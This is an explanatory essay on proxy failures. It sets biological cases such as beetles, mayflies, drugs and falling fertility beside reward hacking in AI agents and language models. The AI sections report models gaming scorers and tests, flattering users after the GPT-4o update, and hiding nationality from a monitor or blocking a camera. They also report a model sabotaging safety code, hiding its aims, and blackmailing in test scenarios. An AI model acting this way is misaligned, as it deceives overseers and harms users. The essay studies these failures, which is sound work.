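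Without checked answers, the model eventually learned to exploit the remaining flaw. Around training step 270, its step scores rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and it began to produce replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer rated each part of a reply using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening got a high score even when no solution followed. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

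Checking answers with a program isn't a complete safeguard either. In a training run that gave step scores double weight, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding solutions flagged by a repetition detector, the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed.

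Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar failures with two published scorers. They trained a small language model on AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. One scorer estimated the chance of eventual success, and the researchers used its score for the last step. That score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The other scorer looked for errors, and they used its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the model got a perfect score and 0% accuracy by always writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

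To find out what the first scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and the rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the improvement. The model was small and the problems were hard, so it had little chance of scoring well through correct reasoning. A stronger model might have improved its reasoning for longer before it started to exploit the scorer.

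Language-model agents that use tools show the same pattern. In the video-editing experiments of *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), the reward for good steps kept rising after the 30th update while the reward for results fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Gradually removing the step reward between updates 20 and 30 prevented much of the damage, but the agent's average score across three types of task was still only 0.568, barely above the 0.559 it achieved with a reward for results alone.

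Other methods limit the reward an agent can get from a step. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent that should fix and retest a program could satisfy the requirement by running the same test several times. It adds a score of −1 for such behaviour and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't accumulate positive reward from this score. With only this penalty, an agent could get the top score by doing nothing, so it also needs a separate reward for progress or results.

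*AttnSR* (2026) ties step rewards closely to the result. It uses the model's attention, which measures how much one part of a text influences another, to estimate which earlier steps mattered for the final response. It then rewards or penalizes those steps depending on the outcome, so a step that looks good but leads to failure gets no reward. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, this improved performance and reduced the number of interactions by 29.9%.

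### Approval in place of outcomes

Linking each step to the final result helps a robot choose the right door, but it also gives an agent a reason to use early steps to make later ones easier to cheat on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, deliberately breaks the link. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest

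reward now + γ × learned value of the next state

while a MONA agent chooses the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the door example, an overseer who knows the building could assign −10 to the near door and −4 to the far one, and the robot would take the far door. These are the same numbers as in Dean and Lin's repair, but they come from the overseer's prediction instead of the robot's experience. If the robot discovered a shortcut that the overseer didn't know about, the robot would have no incentive to use it.

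Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a language model that first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for valid and correct tests, and again for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the later reward did not affect how the model learned to write tests, so it had no incentive to make them easy. It received less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use.

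In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model made about the best decisions possible without knowing nationality.

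The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box made up for the penalty on up to 100 extra steps. A MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but it could often still do so without blocking the camera.

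The protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The hidden signals returned, because the summarising model could now get higher approval by influencing the copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and examines how much approval can depend on outcomes before the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

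MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and an agent could mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could still detect and correct. They intended it mainly for later systems whose plans people can no longer reliably check.

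## How have proxies misled evolved organisms?

Natural selection is slow to correct an animal's inherited rewards, and nobody checks whether they still serve their purpose. In the meantime, a preference can mislead an animal when its surroundings have changed, when another species exploits the preference, or when an electric current or a drug acts directly on the animal's brain.

### Beer bottles and asphalt

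In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. They then placed four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted the bottles. The males stayed until the researchers pulled them off, and one held on while ants bit its genitals, according to the pair's 1983 report, *Beetles on the Bottle*, quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013).

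Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and dimpled. The beer bottles that males tried to mate with were larger, the same brown, and had small bumps around the base. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne explains that larger females carry more eggs, so evolution favoured males that went for the biggest brown female in sight. This preference needed no upper size limit as long as nothing else brown and shiny in the bush was bigger than a female. Gwynne and Rentz inferred this explanation from the bottles' resemblance to females, and their four bottles can't show whether a male would choose a bottle over a real female nearby.

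Gwynne and Rentz told Live Science that the brewery never answered their letter and that they couldn't verify why it removed the bumps from its bottles. The story is often told as if the brewery did it to save the beetles, and KUNC reports this as fact. The beetles still make the same kind of mistake. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that park rangers putting up road signs saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety gear. Mitchell adds that the bottles never threatened the species, because vast areas of bush had none. For the same reason, selection against the preference must have been weak.

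Biologists call such cases *evolutionary traps*. An *ecological trap* is the version that involves habitat, in which an animal settles by preference in a place where it does worse than it would elsewhere. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set three criteria for showing that one exists:

1. The animals prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally.
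2. Survival or reproduction differs between the two.
3. The animals do worse in the habitat they prefer, or in one of two they like equally.

Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that reported a trap or that others had cited as reporting one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three criteria. Many of the rest had only counted animals, but a poor habitat can be crowded because stronger rivals have driven weaker animals out of a better one.

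One of the three strongest cases involves mayflies, which normally lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six species beside a mountain creek near Budapest. They suspected that the insects recognise water by polarised light, meaning light that vibrates mainly in one direction. Water and smooth, dark asphalt both reflect light that vibrates mostly horizontally.

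To test this, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, changed their positions at random, and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. The table shows the totals from their 24 counts of one species on one evening in May 1997.

| Surface | Relative brightness | Degree of polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
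| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 1 |

Neither darkness nor warmth can explain the difference, because the plastic and the black cloth were about equally dark and all the test surfaces were at the same temperature. The swarm followed the plastic when the researchers held it flat and carried it away, but mayflies ignored a sheet held upright, which doesn't reflect horizontally polarised light.

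Light reflected from dry asphalt was 31% polarised and more uniform than light reflected from the rippling creek. Robertson and Hutto therefore think a road can attract mayflies more strongly than a stream does. The experiment is less direct evidence for this, since the sheets competed with one another and not with the creek. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any she lays on a road die.

Mayflies have not yet evolved to avoid this mistake. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, describe females that fly upstream along a creek, reach a bridge and turn off along the road. A female that has laid all her eggs on asphalt has no chance to learn from the mistake. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that traps can be very stable when animals inherit a fixed preference for a habitat, because such preferences evolve slowly.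 Road builders could help sooner by using lighter, rougher asphalt, since patches of it did not attract mayflies.

### Why moths circle lamps

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed flying insects with high-speed cameras and found that the insects mostly circled a lamp instead of flying straight at it, and kept turning their backs towards it. According to Live Science, the team collected 477 videos covering 10 insect orders. This points to a different explanation from the long-held view that moths seek light, so a moth at a lamp may not be another example of an animal pursuing the wrong thing.

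At night the sky is normally brighter than the ground, so an insect can stay upright by keeping its back to the brightest area. Near a lamp, this reflex sends it off course. The World (2024) describes three results. An insect flying beside the lamp tilts and loops around it. One that passes under the lamp curves upwards until it stalls and falls, and one that passes over it often flips upside down and crashes.

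Brightness is a proxy here for the direction "up", not for anything the insect finds rewarding, so a lamp can trap a moth without the moth liking it. The explanation has gaps. The cameras recorded only insects that were already close, so the reflex may not explain what brings them from far away. A few species, including fruit flies, could also fly over a lamp without flipping.

Selection may have begun to weaken moths' attraction to lamps. Altermatt and Ebert (2016) collected caterpillars of the spindle ermine moth from dark and brightly lit areas, raised them under the same conditions and tested 1,048 adults. Moths from the lit areas flew to a lamp about 30% less often. Because the moths were all raised alike, the difference was probably inherited. However, the moths from lit areas may simply fly less, in which case they may also find fewer mates and flowers.

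### Exploitation by other species

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied *supernormal stimuli*, artificial objects that produce a stronger response than the natural ones they imitate. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that a thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Selection had shaped how chicks responded to real bills, none of which looked like the rod.

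A road or a rod resembles the real thing by accident, but a parasite can evolve to produce whatever signal works best on its host. The common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs or young. Reed warblers then bring the chick about as much food as they would bring four of their own.

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated why reed warblers bring a cuckoo chick so much food. They put a single blackbird or thrush chick, about the size of a young cuckoo, in reed warbler nests, and the parents brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the parents fed the substitute chick as much as a cuckoo. A cuckoo calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and so exploits the parents' response to begging, which is usually a good guide to how much food a nest needs.

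Many hosts have evolved some defence. Some throw out eggs that look different from their own, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that match the host's. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of nests that contained a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. A parasite, unlike a beer bottle, can evolve in response to its host's defences, so the host may never be free of the problem.

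### Current in the brain

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner bypassed rats' senses by implanting electrodes in their brains and letting them press a lever to turn on a brief current. When the electrode was in certain areas, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours and almost stopped pressing when the researchers turned off the current.

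Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, but an electric current used as a reward meets no bodily need, so the animal may never be satisfied.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where stimulation is also rewarding, kept eating.

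The short session contributed to this result. Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave rats access to both food and stimulation 24 hours a day. The rats pressed for stimulation at a high rate for weeks but still ate, slept and maintained their weight. Stimulation can therefore keep a rat from meeting a need when time is short, but it didn't eliminate hunger. Wild rats don't encounter electrodes, so natural selection has had no opportunity to correct this behavior.

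### Drugs

Addictive drugs also act directly on the brain, and many of them increase dopamine. In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) argues that the brain's way of assigning value evolved where resources were limited, and that modern markets supply products designed to exploit it. The article is a commentary with no new data, but others have proposed and tested specific mechanisms.

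One proposal starts from the prediction error. A fig that is exactly as good as expected produces no error, so its learned value stops rising. In a 2004 model, the neuroscientist David Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

δ = the larger of (ordinary error + D) and D

The error then can't fall below D. If D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, every dose adds at least 0.1 to the drug's learned value. After a hundred doses that value has risen by at least 10, and it eventually exceeds the learned value of any food.

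This model makes a testable prediction. An animal that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If a drug always produced a positive error, the animal should learn about the tone anyway. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this with cocaine, and their rats learned little about the added signal, so cocaine's value, at least in that experiment, did not keep growing as the model implies.

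According to Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory of *incentive sensitisation*, repeated drug use makes the brain systems behind "wanting" more reactive, especially to cues such as a syringe or a familiar bar, but doesn't increase "liking". The change can last for years after a person stops using the drug. Wyvell and Berridge (2001) found that rats that had earlier received amphetamine worked harder for sugar when a sugar cue appeared, though they showed no sign of liking the sugar more. The theory would explain why someone can relapse long after withdrawal has ended and without expecting much pleasure.

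However, sensitised rats don't choose drugs over everything. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine, which acts directly on the brain, and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Nearly all of them (94%) preferred the saccharin.

Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between a dose and opening a door to spend a short time with another rat. The rats almost always chose company. This held for both sexes, at different doses, after long periods without the drug, and even for rats that scored high on a test modelled on the psychiatric criteria for addiction. Rats that had abstained from methamphetamine by choosing company also didn't show the increase in craving that usually follows weeks without the drug.

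These results count strongly against the idea that a drug overpowers every natural reward. They are less of a problem for incentive sensitisation, the theory that cues can trigger excessive wanting, because it doesn't require animals to choose the drug every time. More rats went back to the drug, however, when Venniro and colleagues delayed the company or added an electric shock. For people with an addiction, the alternatives, such as regaining a family's trust, are often slow and uncertain.

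Selection may have changed how some people respond to alcohol. A gene variant common in East Asia speeds up the first step in breaking alcohol down, and people who carry it have a lower risk of alcoholism. Peng and colleagues (2010) estimated that it spread 7,000 to 10,000 years ago, around the time people there began to farm rice and could ferment it. This timing fits selection against alcoholism, but the variant may have spread for another reason. Purified drugs and syringes are far too recent for selection to have produced a similar response to them.

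### Food

Saccharin and overeating look like the same mistake, but Keramati and Gutkin explain them differently. In their account, an animal seeks saccharin because its taste makes the animal overestimate how far it will reduce hunger. For overeating, they instead add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food:

r = D(H before) − D(H after) + T

The bonus, T, doesn't depend on need. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and each bite supplies one unit of energy. Without the bonus, an animal that has just reached its set point would get a reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for another bite, so it stops. If T is 8, that bite brings a reward of 7 and the next three bring 5, 3 and 1, so the animal stops four units above its set point. In general, it overshoots by T/(2K), where K is the energy in a bite, as if the set point had moved.

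Keramati and Gutkin based the bonus on evidence that stimulating opioid receptors in a rat's brain makes the rat eat more fatty food, and that very tasty food releases a lot of dopamine. But the formula doesn't explain where T comes from. Any reward that persists when an animal is full would produce the same overshoot.

Experiments that separate taste from nutrition suggest that obesity is rising because of signals from the gut, which are slower than taste and reach the dopamine system through nerves. According to Dayan, recent evidence doesn't support the idea that manufacturers have caused the rise by making food more delicious.

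A trial in people points the same way. Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. They could eat as much as they liked, with ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two. The meals on offer had the same total calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, although they rated the two diets as equally pleasant. The trial doesn't show that gut signals were the cause, because people also ate the ultra-processed food faster and it had more calories per bite.

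If taste is the main cause of overeating, the proxy is inaccurate, as with saccharin. If the gut is the main cause, the signal may measure calories quite accurately, but more calories no longer help. Robertson and Hutto make a similar distinction for habitats, where a trap can form because the cue has changed or because the place has become worse while the cue stayed the same. Blander food should reduce overeating if taste is the main cause, but would do little if people are responding to the calories.

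Natural selection has had little time to reduce overeating, because cheap, energy-rich food has been plentiful for only a few generations in most countries. Much of the harm, such as heart disease, also comes after people have had their children, which weakens selection against overeating.

### Fewer children

The fall in fertility is probably the largest proxy failure in humans, measured by fitness. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in the early 2020s, according to United Nations estimates. Contraception, which lets people have sex without conceiving, is only part of the explanation, because birth rates in much of Europe fell long before the pill.

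Having few children reduced fitness over several generations in Sweden. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used records of 14,000 people born there between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants up to 2009, to test whether the better-off children of small families went on to have more children themselves. People from smaller families, and their own children, tended to be better educated and richer, but this didn't lead to more descendants.

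Rayo and Robson treat the fall in fertility as evidence that people care about other things besides offspring. That seems right, and contraception shows it more clearly than the beetle and mayfly examples do. Mayflies can't tell a road from a stream, but people who use contraception know how sex leads to children, so telling them more about reproduction wouldn't change their minds. Evolution gave people desires for sex, love, comfort and status, which used to result in children, but apparently not an overriding desire for as many descendants as possible, since sperm banks need to pay donors.

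Many people still want one or two children very much, and some go through years of fertility treatment. Others adopt, and love children who carry none of their genes. They want to raise children, which is a different goal from spreading their genes, even though the two nearly always went together in the past.

Fitness determined which of our ancestors' traits survived, but nobody is obliged to adopt it as a goal, so a person who has few or no children has not failed. A couple who use contraception may get just what they want from sex and from the rest of their lives. Someone who keeps taking a drug while trying to quit, however, is defeating their own aims. Low birth rates include some failures of this kind too, since people in many rich countries have fewer children on average than they say they would like.

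Natural selection still acts on humans, though slowly. Kong and colleagues (2017) studied more than 100,000 Icelanders and found that gene variants associated with longer schooling had become slightly rarer over the twentieth century, mainly because people who carried them had fewer children. The average genetic score for schooling fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Where contraception is easy to get, the number of children people have probably depends more on how much they want children than on how much they want sex, so selection may gradually strengthen the desire for children. If this happens at anything like the Icelandic rate, changes in housing costs, work and custom will affect birth rates much sooner.

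## How have proxies misled learning agents?

Evolution needs generations to correct a misleading preference, while a designer can rewrite a machine's reward in an afternoon. But the designer has to notice the problem first, and an agent can get high reward while doing something nobody wanted. Sometimes the designer rewards the wrong thing, and sometimes the agent learns a different goal from the right reward. An agent might also interfere with the signal that carries the reward.

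### The boat, the coin and the delusion box

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but its reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them each time. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

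As DeepMind (2020) points out, the targets acted as a shaping reward that changed which behaviour earned the most reward, so the agent steering the boat had the same incentive as the agent that rode its bicycle in circles. OpenAI suggested that agents could imitate human players, receive some human feedback, or infer the purpose of a racing game from many similar games. But if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most of those games, an agent using the last method may treat it as harmless where it is dangerous.

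In *CoinRun*, another video game, the reward matched the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward in training, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from the reward.

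This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. In Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, the agent must earn little reward, and its behaviour must be better described as pursuing some goal than as following a rule with no goal. An agent that simply fell into a pit wouldn't count.

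The success rate alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a designer has to know which features to vary separately. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

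A sub-goal can replace the intended goal in the same way. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it always made sense to collect them. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

The third kind of failure began as a thought experiment. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and that the agent can program to change what it observes. Their idealised agents consider every possible future and take the action with the highest expected total utility, which no real computer could do. An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

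It would do so even without being certain that the box existed. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because no step can bring more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, for example, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

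Agents that seek a particular goal, or that try to predict what they will observe, would also use the box, because it can show them a false success or a very predictable picture. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would mostly leave it alone, since it learns nothing from pictures it has programmed itself. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes that these arguments aren't complete proofs and that a knowledge-seeking agent is too specialised for most purposes. He proposes judging success by the agent's model of the world instead of by its raw observations.

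Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to alter an agent's program, which made the agent mortal in a sense. They added an agent whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged. Unless the environment altered agents that didn't use the box, this agent would avoid the box, because it couldn't detect danger from false observations. It may also stop exploring. If an action deletes its program for one step, the agent will never try that action again after enough bad experiences, so it can't find out whether the action has become harmless.

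The reward-maximising agent ends up behaving like this survival agent. Once it has programmed the box, it gets the maximum reward for as long as its own program stays intact, so all it has left to do is protect that program. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a special case in which the agent can still receive accurate information about the world. Unlike this agent, the rats that starved while pressing for brain stimulation did not foresee that they had to stay alive to keep receiving it.

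### Tests that reward guessing

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucination*. Developers want a model that answers correctly and admits when it doesn't know, but most of the tests they use to compare models count only correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing can't lower a model's score on such a test, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

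OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last column of the table shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On a scoreboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini wins, although it gives almost three times as many wrong ones.

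Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident a model has to be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is above t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it gains 0.2 on average, while one that is 60% sure would lose 0.6.

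This score is still a proxy, and a model that refused every question would get zero and beat both models in the last column of the table. The proposal also rests on an argument about incentives, since Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model with the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. They make a good case for changing the main tests instead of adding a separate hallucination test, which would count for little beside the many that reward guessing.

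Hallucination starts when a language model first learns to predict text, because some facts appear too rarely for it to learn them. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Test scores that reward guessing help to explain why later training doesn't remove the problem.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

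People can also reward bluffing when they rate a model's answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their ratings picks up the same bias.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A reward based on approval had helped make the new version *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

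OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mixture of rewards, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The ratings may be only part of the cause, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

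The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have made the update look better. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Despite this, OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, released the update based on the test and trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

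The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and block releases for bad behaviour even when the measurements looked good. These steps should help catch a bad reward, but they don't improve the reward itself. OpenAI also said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy.

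### Code that passes the test

A developer who trains a model to program wants working software, but usually rewards code that passes automatic tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports how often models exploited this difference. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of tasks. One likely reason for the higher rate on RE-Bench is that models could see how the scoring worked.

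o3 didn't seem to have misunderstood the tasks. When METR described the cheating to o3 and asked ten times whether this behavior followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. Asking it to solve tasks in the intended way made little difference to how often it cheated.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication by a software engineer, reports that METR found cheating in nearly every attempt at one RE-Bench task. The engineer judged that seven attempts in a batch of ten looked genuine. The rate of cheating evidently depends on the model, the task and who decides what counts as cheating.

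A model can learn to cheat from a few bad examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gave models a mathematical problem and access to the program that checked their answers. The proxy was passing the check, the intended goal was a correct solution, and the researchers could measure both. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the worked examples used for training contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers often train one model on solutions written by another, so they could pass on the cheating without knowing it.

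*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tests a way to reduce cheating by adjusting a model's internal activity while it works. The study used one model and mainly one set of programming tasks, and calculated the adjustment from few examples of cheating, so it is too early to know how widely the method works.

### From cheating to sabotage

Learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a model to much worse behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model was rewarded for passing tests, though the intended goal was correct code. One way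 to cheat was to end the program before any test could run, so that it appeared to have passed.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about appearing well-behaved while hiding its real aims. It also cooperated with malicious people. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to many others *emergent misalignment*.

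Ordinary safety training based on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. A third remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently, cheating teaches a model something like "I am the kind of system that breaks rules" only when it goes against the model's instructions.

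In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a publicly available model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model had to cheat to do well. They then measured misconduct in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

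Before that training began, they also tried to change the model's view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

| How the researchers presented cheating | Learned to cheat? | Misconduct score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about how to cheat, no approval | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Instructions that call it acceptable | Yes | About the same as models that never cheated |
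| Earlier documents that approve of it | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The documents seemed to have worked, since the model spoke well of cheating, kept to this view in debate, and approved of its own cheating. But after training it behaved worse than models that had never read the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. They had only four training runs with the documents and five without, but the two sets of scores don't overlap.

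The inoculation prompt isn't reliable yet. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which it had no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misconduct, so that it appears only when the model meets particular cues. The evidence that misconduct spreads is stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews further work in which models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating went on to cheat in new settings, and sometimes to misbehave more broadly.

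### Is training like evolution?

Many writers on AI safety use evolution to argue that training may not produce the goals a designer wants. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants.
2. Humans nevertheless pursue other things, such as food, love and status.
3. Training shapes an agent in much the same way as selection shaped humans.
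4. Training may therefore produce agents that pursue something other than their reward.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this argument its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that earns high reward. That network may itself search for ways to reach some goal, as a human does, and that goal need not be the reward. Any goal that led to the same behaviour during training would have earned the same reward, and a simple proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that a network with a different goal might detect that it was being trained and behave as its designers wanted only until they stopped changing it.

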